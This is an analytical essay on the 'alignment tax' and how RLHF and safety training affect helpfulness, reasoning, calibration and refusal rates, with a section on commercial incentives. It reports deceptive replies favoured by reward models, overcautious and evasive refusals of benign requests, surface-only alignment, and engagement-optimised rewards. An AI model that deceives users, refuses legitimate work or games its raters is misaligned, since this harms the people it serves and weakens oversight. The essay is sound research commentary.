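For much of the training, the reward rose in a nearly straight line when Bai and colleagues plotted it against the square root of the drift:

reward gained ≈ c × √D(π‖π₀)

Here c is a constant, and D is the drift, which is the logarithm from OpenAI's penalty averaged over the model's own responses. π₀ now stands for the model at the start.

Their explanation treats training as a small step of size δ away from the starting model. The drift is zero at the start and cannot go below zero, so for small steps it grows as δ². The gain in reward grows as δ, because the starting model had not been tuned for reward and had plenty of room to improve. As long as the changes stay small, the gain should therefore grow as the square root of the drift, so doubling it should take four times as much drift.

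Since the line stayed straight for so long, most of the training seems to have made only small changes. Bai and colleagues conjecture that the straight portion could mark training that concentrates a model on part of what it could already do, as distinct from training that teaches new skills. Later experiments tested that distinction more directly.

### Honesty and bias

The bonus would matter less if the trained models had become more persuasive without becoming more honest. RLHF raised the large models' scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common myths, and the improvement grew with model size. RLHF closed a little less than half of the gap between a base model tested without worked examples and one tested with them.

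The workers' feedback was a weak guide to honesty. The researchers had told them that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred answers containing web links that did not work. In a test conversation about American presidential elections, a reward model trained on such choices scored a false reply far above an honest one. In the honest reply, the assistant says it doesn't know the answer and suggests searching the web. In the false one, it pretends to have searched and says there are 270 electors (there are 538, and 270 is the number needed to win). Bai and colleagues conclude that human raters stop penalising errors once they become subtle enough, and they doubt that RLHF is the best way to make models honest.

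The trained models wrote more favourably about every racial and religious group in the test, but this does not mean that they treated the groups more equally. Their gender bias closely followed that of the models they started from. The researchers also worried that their methods might make models aligned only "on the surface", and higher test scores do not settle that worry.

### What harmlessness cost

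Bai and colleagues found that making large models harmless also made them less helpful. A reader could easily conclude the opposite from their summary, which says that their training can be combined with special skills "without any degradation in alignment or performance". *The case for a negative alignment tax* quotes that passage as an example of its thesis.

The test scores compare trained models with base models, so they don't measure how much helpfulness a model loses when it is also trained to be harmless. That requires a comparison with models trained for helpfulness alone. When workers judged only helpfulness, they preferred those models to the ones trained for both. Bai and colleagues call this a "clear tension" between helpfulness and harmlessness.

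The combined models were still very helpful, and far more so than the base models, so by that comparison the tax on helpfulness was negative. It was positive when they were compared with the most helpful model Anthropic could build. The second comparison matters more for competition, because a company that can do RLHF can leave out the harmlessness data, and a rival that includes it will have a slightly less helpful product.

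Models trained to be harmless as well as helpful lose some helpfulness but are much harder to misuse. Workers found it far easier to provoke harmful answers from the helpfulness-only models. Anthropic studied this defence further in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (September 2022), using 38,961 attacks on models of 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. Models trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless became harder to provoke as they grew. There was no such trend in plain models, models given only a prompt, or models that wrote several answers and kept the one a reward model scored highest.

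The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness inside the reward model did shrink with size. Bai and colleagues trained reward models on 42,000 comparisons each, varying the share of harmlessness data from none to all in steps of 10%. A reward model trained on only one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other. This makes sense because when someone asks for help with a robbery, the most helpful response is also the most harmful, and a reward model trained only on helpfulness will nearly always score it highest. Larger reward models handled uneven mixtures better.

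In another experiment, they kept all the data and changed how much each kind counted. Training a reward model means minimising a loss, which for a single comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the better response. If it gave 88%, the loss is about 0.13, and if it gave 12%, the loss is about 2.1. The researchers combined the losses on the two datasets as

L_total = L_helpfulness + λ × L_harmlessness

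and tried λ = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. A larger λ makes mistakes about harmlessness more expensive. Average accuracy on the two kinds of comparison was higher at 2 or 3 than at 1. This is roughly what one would expect from the amounts of data, since there were about 2.2 helpfulness comparisons for every one about harmlessness.

Raising λ from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the 13-million-parameter reward model but by only 1.5% in the 52-billion-parameter one. Bai and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at telling reasonable requests from harmful ones. Such a model can favour full answers to reasonable requests and refusals of harmful ones, so learning helpfulness and learning harmlessness interfere less with each other.

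These percentages measure how well a reward model judges existing answers, not how helpful the finished assistant is. A good reward model makes it possible to train an assistant that is both helpful and harmless, but the assistant still has to learn to write the answers, and the workers' preferences show that some loss of helpfulness remained. Bai and colleagues expected this loss to persist, writing that caution "may cut into model performance on the margin".

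One of their own results favors the combined model instead. They hired professional writers to compose conversations in which an assistant gives nearly ideal answers. They then generated 17 answers to each prompt from each model and used the one their reward model ranked in the middle. Workers preferred the combined model's answers to the writers' 56% of the time, and the helpfulness-only model's answers 51% of the time. Converting these figures to reward scores gives the combined model a lead of 0.2 points, so it should win about 55% of direct comparisons with the helpfulness-only model.

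The researchers noticed that this contradicts their other rankings. They presume that the writers' prompts differed from the ones workers usually wrote, and describe many of the writers' prompts as "softball questions". The result gives reason to doubt that harmlessness training makes a model less helpful on easy, friendly requests. It is weak evidence about other requests, because caution rarely changes an assistant's answers when nobody asks for anything sensitive. The same limitation applies to the finding that models matched professional writers, and Bai and colleagues thought their models still fell well short of a capable human assistant.

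### Why early models refused too much

Earlier in the project, many of the models gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive. They recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had trained these models too much on harmlessness and not enough on helpfulness.

Harmlessness is easier to learn than helpfulness. A model can earn a high harmlessness score by recognising a risky request and writing something like "I can't answer that", but to earn a high helpfulness score it has to do whatever the user wants, and do it well. When the researchers scored an early model separately on the two kinds of prompt, its harmlessness scores had already reached the top of the range in the human data, while its helpfulness scores were still well within their range. Further training rewarded the model for refusing before it had learned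 to be properly useful.

The method of collecting data made this worse. In red-teaming conversations, workers chose the more harmful response at each turn and continued from it, so the conversations became more harmful as they went on. After the first turn, the data rarely included a thoughtful reply to a harmful request. The reward model learned what an assistant should not do but had almost no examples of what it should do instead, so a flat refusal was the best response it had learned to reward.

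Bai and colleagues wanted an assistant closer to a "hostage negotiator", one that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps tries to talk the person out of it. To train one, they proposed asking workers to choose the best response in these conversations. Early on, they had tried asking for the less harmful response, but some workers found it confusing to provoke a model and reward its good behavior at the same time, and made mistakes. As a partial fix, the researchers used a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning.

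The final model still showed traces of the problem. When the prompt asked who the most beautiful person is, it replied that it was just an AI assistant and had no opinion. That refusal is only dull, but others could do harm. When someone asked what to do if they no longer wanted to live, the middle-ranked of the model's 17 answers was that it did not understand the question. A reward model that scores evasion as safe can therefore make the final model somewhat less safe as well as less helpful.

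Much of the tax that Bai and colleagues measured may thus reflect how they gathered their data. They attribute the workers' preference for the helpfulness-only models partly to a shortage in their data of good replies to harmful requests. If so, better data should reduce the tax.

The researchers also tried screening requests before they reach the assistant. Their filter measures how far the numbers inside a language model, as it processes a request, lie from the usual pattern for helpfulness conversations. Without any harmful examples to learn from, the best version rated a harmful request as more unusual than an ordinary one about 85% of the time. With ten examples, the figure rose to about 94%. The filter does not change how the assistant answers the requests that get through, but each false alarm turns away a user with an innocent question.

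### Rewarding refusals that explain themselves

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, December 2022) confirms that the helpfulness-only model was both more helpful and more harmful than the combined one. It traces the evasive answers to the crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive responses to harmful requests.

Their remedy replaced human judgments of harm with a model's judgments, guided by short written principles:

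1. A helpfulness-only model answers a harmful request, often by complying.
2. The researchers have the model criticise its answer in the light of a principle drawn at random from a list of 16, and then rewrite it. They repeat this several times.
3. They train a base model on the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.
4. The resulting model writes pairs of answers to harmful requests, and another model picks the better of each pair according to a principle.
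5. They train a reward model on about 183,000 of these machine judgments and 135,000 human judgments of helpfulness, and finish with reinforcement learning as before.

The finished models were "virtually never evasive" and usually explained their objections. At a given level of helpfulness, they were less harmful than the models trained entirely on human feedback. A change in the training data could therefore, within a year, reduce how much helpfulness a model lost by being made harmless.

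Part of the improvement depends on how the raters scored the answers. For these tests, Bai and colleagues told them to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one when both were equally harmless. Under this rule, the older combined model's lead in harmlessness over the helpfulness-only model shrank considerably. The researchers believe that penalising evasion lowered the combined model's score and raised the helpfulness-only model's. In April, workers had probably rated the combined model as safer partly because they preferred evasive answers.

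Helpfulness and harmlessness still conflicted. When Bai and colleagues scored the rewritten answers with reward models trained on human feedback, the harmlessness score rose with each revision and the score for pure helpfulness fell. Too much reinforcement learning also made the models overly harsh with people who made harmful requests, or led them to add the same comforting phrases to most of their replies, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

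## New ability or easier use: what later measurements show

An "alignment bonus" may mean that a model has gained an ability, that users can more easily reach an ability it already had, or that the model is worth more money. These can be very different. For example, a base model that answers correctly only after careful prompting has the ability, but users can't easily reach it.

Suppose such a model gets 40% of exam questions right when a user just asks them, and 70% when an expert puts five worked examples before each question. RLHF then raises the score on plain questions to 70% and leaves the expert's score unchanged. The 30-point gain reflects easier use rather than new ability, because anyone who knew how to prompt the model could already get 70%. The model's commercial value has probably risen a great deal, since few customers will write five worked examples before asking a question.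 If the expert's score had also risen, to 80%, those ten points would have been new ability.

A model's commercial value can rise even if all its test scores stay the same, for instance because a company becomes willing to release it to the public. Bai and colleagues expected aligned models to be more "user-friendly and deployable" than raw ones, and saw little reason to deploy unaligned ones.

People who welcome a negative alignment tax because companies will adopt a profitable method need only show that RLHF is profitable, whether it adds new ability or makes existing ability easier to use. The difference matters more to people who fear the negative tax. New ability would make AI more powerful directly, but if RLHF only improves access, their concern has to be about what companies do with the extra money and attention.

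In practice, new ability is hard to distinguish from easier use. The best score anyone has obtained from a model is only a lower bound on its ability, since someone may later find a better prompt.

### Evidence for easier access

Most of the 2022 evidence resembles the example above. After RLHF, Anthropic's large models scored higher on tests without worked examples and about the same on tests with them. In programming, a good prompt did slightly better than RLHF.

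Bai and colleagues called their own question, whether RLHF teaches skills or only narrows a model's behavior, "subtle, perhaps ill-defined", but they had one more piece of indirect evidence. Instead of training a model, one can have it write N answers and keep the k that the reward model scores highest. This shifts the output away from the model's usual behavior by an amount of drift equal to

ln(N / k)

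so keeping the best of 16 answers gives a drift of about 2.8. In the earlier OpenAI work on summaries, the reward from this kind of selection rose with drift in much the same way as the reward from RLHF did in Anthropic's models. For much of its course, then, RLHF may act like a selection from answers the model could already have written.

That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because by the same formula a drift of 20 corresponds to picking the best of nearly half a billion answers. If a model gives a good answer only once in half a billion attempts, the ability it "already has" is of no practical use.

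OpenAI made a more direct comparison in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On the multiple-choice parts of a range of exams, GPT-4 averaged 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after. OpenAI concluded that the model's ability on exams came mostly from its original training on text. The prompts contained worked examples with explanations, which gave the base model the help that base models need. With that help, RLHF added almost no ability on this kind of test, in what was then one of the strongest models. However, an average can hide gains and losses that cancel out, and multiple-choice scores are weak evidence about performance on long pieces of work.

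### Forgetting in small models

Other researchers looked for losses and found them. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), Lin, Lin and colleagues trained OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They first taught it to follow instructions by imitation and used that version as the baseline, so their comparison isolates the effect of the later training to increase reward.

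For that step, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts. A reward model picked the best answer to each prompt, and the researchers trained the model to imitate those answers, then repeated the cycle. As the reward rose, scores on reading comprehension and French-to-English translation kept falling. Scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell, so the same test could show a bonus or a tax depending on when training stopped.

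Lin and colleagues then compared ways of limiting the damage, including stopping early, penalising changes to the model's weights (its parameters) and restricting which changes training could make. A much simpler method beat nearly all of them. It takes each weight in the model before and after RLHF and averages the two:

w = (1 − a) × w_before + a × w_after

where a is a number between 0 and 1. It needs no further training. OpenAI's remedy of mixing in original training text did better than averaging on reading comprehension but worse on common sense and translation. The researchers suspect that their sample of text, a tiny fraction of the original, contained too little practice for some skills.

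A refined version, which averages different layers of the network in different proportions, also worked on larger models. On Zephyr-7B-β, it raised the share of answers that GPT-4 judged better than its own from 8.1% to 9.3%. The reading score rose from 37.5 to 38.9 and the translation score from 36.6 to 37.2. The gains are small but all in the same direction, so at least part of the original loss was avoidable, though some tax remained.

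The finding is consistent with Anthropic's. Bai and colleagues had already reported a severe tax in models below about 10 billion parameters, and all of these models are smaller than that.

### Confidence that no longer means anything

A model can lose calibration as well as accuracy. A model is well calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, and likewise at other confidence levels. Researchers measure this with the expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, so a perfectly calibrated model scores zero.

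Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, compared the official base and instruction-tuned releases of seven open models, from 1 to 27 billion parameters. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a hard exam-style test, rose or fell by no more than 3 points. Calibration error rose in every model, from between 0.02 and 0.07 in the base releases to between 0.33 and 0.66 in the tuned ones.

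In a typical case, Gemma-3-12B's accuracy fell from 42.4% to 39.8%, while its calibration error rose from 0.02 to 0.53. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence must have been around 93%, even though it got six in ten questions wrong. OpenAI had seen a milder version of this in GPT-4.

People comparing two answers can't see these probabilities, so a preference test would not detect the loss. The loss is also awkward because the method is supposed to make models more honest.

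As in the earlier work on forgetting, averaging the weights of the base and tuned models helped. For Llama-3.1-8B on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, Hu and colleagues found that the base model scored 31.5%, the tuned model 29.1% and a mixture of the two 33.0%. The mixture's calibration error was 0.065, compared with 0.320 for the tuned model. In the Gemma family, the best mixtures at 12 and 27 billion parameters beat the tuned models by more than 4 points on MMLU-Pro, which also puts them above the base models. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a model must become less capable in order to follow instructions. However, mixing in the base model also brings back some of its toxic language.

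The accuracy figures also complicate the idea that alignment training improves the performance of large models and harms that of small ones. Among the Gemma models, the two smallest gained accuracy from tuning and the two largest lost some, the reverse of Anthropic's 2022 pattern. But Hu and colleagues were comparing finished products, and companies now do much more than alignment to turn a base model into a finished product.

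### Why comparing a model before and after no longer works

Post-training is everything a developer does to a model after it has learned to predict text. For InstructGPT, this was a small amount of extra training meant to make the model follow instructions. Since then, developers have also used post-training to deliberately teach mathematics, coding and long chains of reasoning. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, made its R1 model by large-scale reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards, followed by a stage aimed at helpfulness and harmlessness. It would be unsurprising if such a model beat its base model on a mathematics test, and the result would not be evidence about alignment.

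Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured the stages separately. They started with s1.1-32B, an open model that other researchers had made by training an instruction-following Qwen model to reason. They then gave it safety training on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses from one of two datasets. DirectRefusal responses contain a short, fixed piece of "thinking" followed by a refusal, while SafeChain responses contain long reasoning before the answer. The table shows the average score on three mathematics and science tests, and the share of 1,000 harmful questions that got a harmful answer, according to an automatic judge.

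| Stage | Reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 40.8 | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4 | 60.4% |
| After reasoning training, then DirectRefusal | 32.5 | 0.8% |
| After reasoning training, then SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8% |

Reasoning training added 22.6 points and safety training took away 7.1, so someone who compared only the starting model with the SafeChain model would report a bonus of 15.5 points. The safety step also halved the rate of harmful answers, but the same person would conclude that post-training had made the model less safe.

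With DirectRefusal, the model became very safe but worse at reasoning than it had been at the start. Its score on a set of competition mathematics problems fell from 40% to 13%. The training took about ten minutes on eight chips, so a large performance tax can come with a trivial development tax.

The results varied a lot between models. Training on SafeChain lowered the GPQA score of DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model by only 1 point, perhaps because another DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain data, so it resembled the model's own reasoning. A third model, LIMO, dropped 8 points on GPQA after training on SafeChain and became no safer.

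Huang and colleagues treat the drop as lost reasoning ability, but the model may still have the ability and have stopped using it. DirectRefusal trains the model to think briefly and in a fixed way. A model with that habit will do badly at competition mathematics even if it could still solve the problems by thinking for longer, and the researchers didn't test whether a prompt could bring the longer thinking back. Short thinking can't be the whole explanation, however, because *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work in which shorter reasoning in the safety examples improved the trade-off between safety and reasoning.

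The experiment is also harsher than what a careful company would do. Huang and colleagues trained only on safety examples, after reasoning training had ended. DeepSeek's account of R1 describes a final stage that trained reasoning, helpfulness and harmlessness together. Other remedies include freezing the weights that matter most for reasoning during safety training. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), such methods reduce the tax but leave a slight one.

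Researchers have started to build the better comparison into their definitions. *SAVeR²* (2026), a November paper on safety training for reasoning models, defines the safety tax as the fall in reasoning performance from the model as it stood just before safety training. This removes the effect of earlier training. But the definition counts any improvement as zero tax, so it can't be used to measure a bonus. It also can't be applied if a company mixes safety examples in throughout training, because there is then no model from just before safety training. In that case the only clean test is to train the model twice, with and without the safety data, much as Anthropic did in 2022 with its helpfulness-only models. This is expensive for today's largest models.

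### A theory of when the tax is negative

Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, offers a mathematical account of why the tax appears in some cases and not in others. At any moment a language model's internal state is a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Young assumes that becoming safer means moving this point in one direction, and becoming better at some task means moving it in another. Training can move the point only a limited distance B, because of the penalty for drift. If α is the angle between the two directions, the most safety that training can add for a given change in ability is

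ΔS = ΔC × cos α + sin α × √(B² − ΔC²)

where ΔS is the gain in safety and ΔC the change in ability.

When B is 1 and the directions are at right angles, training can gain a full unit of safety without changing ability. If the angle is 120°, the directions partly oppose each other, so gaining the full unit of safety lowers ability by half a unit. A developer who refuses to give up any ability can then gain at most 0.87 units of safety. At 60°, gaining the full unit of safety also raises ability by half a unit, which is a negative tax.

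Young's "tax rate" for a single ability is the square of cos α. It is 0.25 at both 60° and 120°, so it measures how strongly safety and ability are linked, but not whether the link is a tax or a bonus, which depends on the sign of cos α.

The theory also predicts that part of the tax shrinks as models get larger. Some of the overlap between safety and an ability exists only because the model has to pack many features into limited space. If the directions are otherwise random, this part of the tax rate averages m/d, where m is the number of unrelated abilities and d is the number of dimensions. With 100 such abilities and 4,096 dimensions, it is about 2.4%, and doubling the dimensions halves it. Overlap that comes from the nature of the tasks remains however large the model gets.

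Young's theorems follow from their assumptions, but Young reports no new measurements to show whether real models represent safety and ability as fixed directions. The formulas fit several earlier findings, including the success of weight averaging. Young doesn't count this as evidence, because any theory that allows everything from a full trade-off to none would also fit them. The useful part is a possible test, plotting the tax on each task against the width of the model to see which taxes shrink.

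### Refusals in 2026

To test whether making a model harmless also made it less helpful, Anthropic asked people in 2022 which answers they found more helpful. By 2026 researchers could count how often commercial models refused harmless requests.

Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, tested Anthropic's then most capable public model on eight sets of medical and biological questions. They compared it with two older Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5, which refused at most 0.4% of the questions on the text tests. The table shows three of those tests.

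| Test | Fable 5 refused | Score if refusals count as wrong | Score on questions it answered | Best of the other three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 17.4% | 79.7% | 96.6% | 96.0% |
| PubMedQA | 20.0% | 65.0% | 81.3% | 76.6% |
| MedXpertQA | 12.4% | 57.7% | 66.1% | 54.6% |

The questions Fable 5 skipped on MedQA were mostly not hard ones, so skipping them did little to inflate its figure in the fourth column. The other three models all correctly answered 215 of the 258 questions that Fable 5 refused or got wrong.

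On RareBench, a test of diagnosing rare diseases, Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases. When Okonkwo and colleagues reworded the prompt, it answered 104 of the refused cases, and its first guess was right in 39% of them. The other models scored 21 to 28% on the whole test. Those 104 cases may have been easier than the rest, but the result gives little sign that the model had lost its medical knowledge.

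Most of the refusals were empty responses with a refusal code, which suggests that something blocked the answer before the model wrote it. In a few cases, the model had already produced a good deal of clinical reasoning when the block came. The model had the ability, but the company withheld access to it. Safety measures like this make a model less useful to a doctor who needs an answer, wherever in the system the block occurs, but these refusals aren't evidence that safety training damages what a model knows.

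How much a model refuses depends heavily on the subject. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biological research prompts and found that Claude Opus 4.7 refused 92% of the benign ones, though there were only 12, each tried five times. Across all the prompts, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek R1 each refused less than 1%. One alternative framing raised the refusal rate of Amazon's Nova Pro from 0.6% to 87%. By contrast, *ARMOR 2025* (2026) found that outright refusals were rare on questions about military law and rules of engagement, with Claude 4.5 Haiku refusing 1.1%.

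A low refusal rate isn't good in itself, since a model can get one by helping everybody. *BioFirewall* (2026) is more informative because it measures refusals separately for 100 biological sequences that stand in for toxins and 100 harmless ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none of either kind. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 57 of the toxin sequences and 37 of the harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.8 distinguished between them better, refusing 71 and 18. Bai and colleagues had suggested in 2022 that larger models might be better at telling reasonable requests from harmful ones, and this difference is consistent with the idea that better judgment reduces the tax.

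*GlobeBench* (2026) tests how well models can simulate an environment in text. Of the 20 models tested, only four, all Claude models, had requests refused by their provider, and Anthropic cited a restriction on harmful cyber content in 99% of those refusals. Anthropic refused 80% of the items for Claude Fable 5 and 41% for its successor, Fable 5.1. It refused 64% for Claude Opus 5 and 41% for Opus 5.5. On the items they did answer, the old and new versions scored about the same (44.2% for Opus 5 and 44.9% for Opus 5.5). Counting refusals as failures changes those scores to about 16% and 26%. A customer would have seen a much better model, but nearly all of the improvement came from Anthropic refusing fewer requests.

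## The case for welcoming the bonus: safe methods that pay get adopted

A company has a reason to cut back refusals that make its product worse, even if they prevent harm. RLHF made the product better, so companies had a reason to adopt it. People who welcomed the 2022 findings hoped that later safety methods would spread for the same reason, without laws or appeals to conscience.

Their argument needs four premises, though supporters seldom state all of them:

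1. Companies adopt training methods that make their products more valuable.
2. RLHF makes language models more valuable.
3. A model trained with RLHF is safer than the model a company would otherwise have sold.
4. Companies that have learned to align today's models will keep doing it when the job needs harder and more expensive methods.

Hardly anyone disputes that companies adopt methods that help sell their products, or that RLHF does this. People disagree about whether RLHF makes models safer, and whether companies will keep adopting safety methods once those methods cost them money.

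### What supporters wrote in 2022

In March 2022, Ouyang and colleagues wrote that if aligning a highly capable AI carried a high tax, companies would have an incentive to leave it unaligned. A method with a low tax was therefore good news, even though the models of 2022 were too weak to be very dangerous. They also expected RLHF to be useful for research, because several proposals for aligning superhuman AI use it as a building block, and because a company that applies it to a real product soon finds out what doesn't work. They acknowledged that researchers who improve existing models don't directly face problems that will arise only with superhuman systems.

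Bai and colleagues went further in April, suggesting that alignment training might soon become part of what people mean by a "foundation model", the general-purpose model on which companies build products. They also expected that developers could do this training before or during training for other skills, so that no unaligned version would exist even halfway through development, though they had not tested this.

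But they also warned that AI as a whole could become less safe if alignment became tied up with "commercial moats". The more a collection of human judgments helps to sell a model, the more reason its owner has to keep the collection secret. They wanted companies to share alignment data and keep it separate from commercial data, and Anthropic released its own helpfulness comparisons. A profitable method may still spread without the data that makes it work well.

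Jan Leike explained the economics in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, published just after ChatGPT's release. Customers can easily leave a company that accepts a performance tax, because their software just sends requests to a model over the internet. Leike thought that being even 10% more expensive could therefore lose a company many customers in the long run. Even a company without rivals would prefer a low tax, since a weaker model is worth less and each day of delay means lost sales. His argument assumes that nobody enforces the same alignment standards on every company.

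Leike's example is DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator. OpenAI launched it with cautious safety restrictions, which got in the way of some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions, and more people adopted them. Leike points out that this is "only correlation", because the products differed in other ways. Anyone could download Stable Diffusion and run it for free, for instance, which would have attracted users whatever its safety rules.

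The DALL·E 2 example complicates the case for welcoming the bonus. Leike sets it beside InstructGPT, which most of OpenAI's customers preferred to base models of similar size. InstructGPT's advantage was helpfulness, while DALL·E 2's restrictions were meant to prevent harm. If both examples are sound, alignment made a product more competitive when it increased helpfulness but less competitive when it restricted use to prevent harm.

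### The argument after ChatGPT

By March 2023, supporters could point to a product with millions of users, and their argument had broadened. A base model can produce almost any kind of text. RLHF greatly narrows that range, but a much larger share of what remains is useful, so customers are paying for the restriction. Businesses will often give up some versatility for reliability.

Some AI abilities have no buyers. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI kills everyone so that it can spend billions of years turning the universe into paperclips. No company could sell a system that plans that far ahead, so a developer would lose nothing by preventing such planning. This argument seems right for the extreme case, but it is much less convincing for planning over months or years, which companies want from AI agents and which an AI would also need in order to work against those companies.

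Leike's argument also assumes fierce competition. In early 2023 a few large and fairly cautious companies dominated the field, and OpenAI had held GPT-4 for about seven months before releasing it that March. Companies with that much slack can accept a small alignment tax, and governments can impose it on all of them, as they do in the nuclear industry. The slack looked smaller by November 2026. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), Paul Christiano described companies pushing on because they expect someone else to do so if they don't. He feared a "race to the bottom among AI developers".

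AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, made the fullest case for a negative tax in *The case for a negative alignment tax* in September 2024. The commercial success of RLHF was obvious by then, so the essay is not evidence of what people thought in 2022. AE Studio thinks a negative tax would be better than a tax of zero because companies that skipped alignment would fall behind, whereas a tax of zero gives them no commercial reason to align their models.

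AE Studio's main example is RLHF. All the leading labs had adopted it, including some that seemed to care little about alignment, because they needed it to compete. Ideally, researchers would find a technique that removed the risk of catastrophe and improved performance so much that nobody could build competitive AI without it. AE Studio doesn't think RLHF is that technique. It says RLHF is imperfect and probably won't work on much more powerful systems. It also warns against passing off ordinary product improvements as safety work.

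The company had surveyed more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers. About 70% disagreed with the view that nobody should do alignment research that might also advance AI's capabilities. They had expected their colleagues to be more hostile to capabilities work than their colleagues were.

AE Studio's other examples are weaker. It cites OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, as the best evidence that rewarding each step of a model's reasoning improves both safety and ability. A reader replied that OpenAI has neither confirmed nor denied in its public documentation that it trained o1 this way. AE Studio is most excited about building something like empathy into AI systems, so that they take others' goals into account by design. In 2024 this was a research programme with no commercial record.

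### The part that sells and the part that protects

The 2022 bonus came mainly from helpfulness training. Bai and colleagues had found that harmlessness training made models less helpful, so a company that wanted only the bonus had a reason to skip harmlessness training.

A reader of AE Studio's essay made this objection in general terms. The reader argued that telling raters to reward helpful answers and ignore harm would probably make the model more capable, since users often complain about refusals. On this view, RLHF has no negative tax, because it is one technique with two uses that companies happened to adopt at the same time.

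AE Studio replied that some techniques can serve either safety or capability, depending on how a developer applies them, while others improve both by their nature. It put RLHF in the second group because the finished GPT-4 differs from the base model in far more than its willingness to use rude words. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection. In 2022 Anthropic had already trained models with and without the harmlessness data, which showed that a developer could leave out the part of RLHF that prevented misuse and keep the rest.

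Harmlessness has some commercial value. A bank doesn't want its chatbot to insult customers, and a company that sells to schools can't offer a model that writes pornography. But these buyers pay to avoid embarrassment, which overlaps only partly with danger. A model that explained to one user in a million how to make a pathogen might never embarrass the bank.

Developers can also use the same training to make a harmful model deliberately. RLHF trains a model to score highly on a reward r, and a developer who replaces r with −r gets a model that produces whatever the raters disliked most. Bai and colleagues note that this has already happened by accident. In 2019, a bug reversed the sign of the reward while researchers were training GPT-2, a predecessor of GPT-3, on human preferences. The model still wrote natural language, but it was now optimised for negative sentiment.

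Few companies would do that deliberately. A more likely problem is a reward that benefits the seller at the user's expense. Bai and colleagues worried about models trained partly for engagement and persuasion. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a customer who wants people to spend as long as possible on its platform, which may not be what those people want. RLHF would serve that customer well, and the method would spread for the reason supporters give, which is that it pays.

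Another reader of the AE Studio essay argued that RLHF could train an AI moderator to find and remove spambots, but could also train the spambots, by having people rate how human a message sounds and how much it makes them want to buy something. The reader thought training the spambots would be easier. On this view, we should ask what a method does to society instead of treating alignment as a quality that a model has more or less of. The reader added that RLHF hides failures, because it teaches models to avoid only the bad behavior that people can recognise.

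AE Studio agreed that RLHF had not solved alignment, but it called the claim that RLHF makes current models worse "empirically false". It argued that without RLHF or a similar method, the most capable models would give instructions for making anthrax or building a bomb to anyone who asked. By default they don't, and AE Studio gave RLHF much of the credit.

This fairly describes the products on sale in 2024, but it depends on what one compares them with. A base model is a poor assistant to everyone, including criminals. InstructGPT gave usable tips on shoplifting, while GPT-3 did not. RLHF for harmlessness thus removes a danger that RLHF for helpfulness did much to create. The net effect may still be good, but one can't show that by comparing a model that refuses to discuss anthrax with an imaginary one that is equally helpful and never refuses.

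### Two reasons the bonus might not last

A third reader of the essay pointed out that "alignment tax" can refer to the average effect of alignment work on how useful AI is, or to how much harder it is to build a safe transformative AI than a dangerous one. If RLHF made every chatbot 20% more useful, but a safe superhuman system took three years longer to build than an unsafe one, the first tax would be negative and the second positive. The 2022 papers measured something like the first, while Christiano and Yudkowsky were worried about the second when they introduced the idea. AE Studio accepted the distinction and replied that it hoped for techniques that would change both.

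There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that the tax can stay negative. Let A be everything a system could do, and let S be the part of A that its safety rules allow. For any measure of success f,

max f over S ≤ max f over A

because every option in S is also in A. A system that always finds the best option can't do better when some options are off limits. One of the essay's readers made much the same argument about agents with a single clear goal, which become less effective at pursuing it if they also have to serve someone else's.

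The 2022 models could gain from alignment because they were far from finding the best way to do what their owners wanted. A base model isn't trained to find the answer that would help the user most, so training it towards helpful answers can rule out many options and still improve the result. As AI systems get closer to finding the best way, there is less room for that kind of gain. AE Studio proposes building other people's goals into the system's own, so that it experiences no restriction. This would remove the conflict inside the system, but a company that cared only about profit would still lose something whenever the system put other people's interests ahead of the company's.

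Cars went through a similar change. Early ones were so dangerous that making them safer was part of making them usable. Later improvements, such as seat belts, annoyed many drivers, and governments had to require them.

### What customers can't see

Anthropic's researchers feared that their training made models aligned only "on the surface". In a footnote, they define alignment as something thorough and fundamental, rather than good behavior in a limited range of situations. They had measured average behavior but had not yet tried to find and remove bad behavior in the worst case, work they expected to become more urgent as AI advanced.

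Customers also judge a product mostly by its average performance. If a model gives a disastrous answer once in 100,000 conversations, almost nobody who tries it will notice, and it will sell as well as a model that never gives one. A company with a million conversations a day would have ten such answers. Customers can therefore reward a company for RLHF while giving it little reason to deal with rare failures, unless someone outside the company finds and publishes them.

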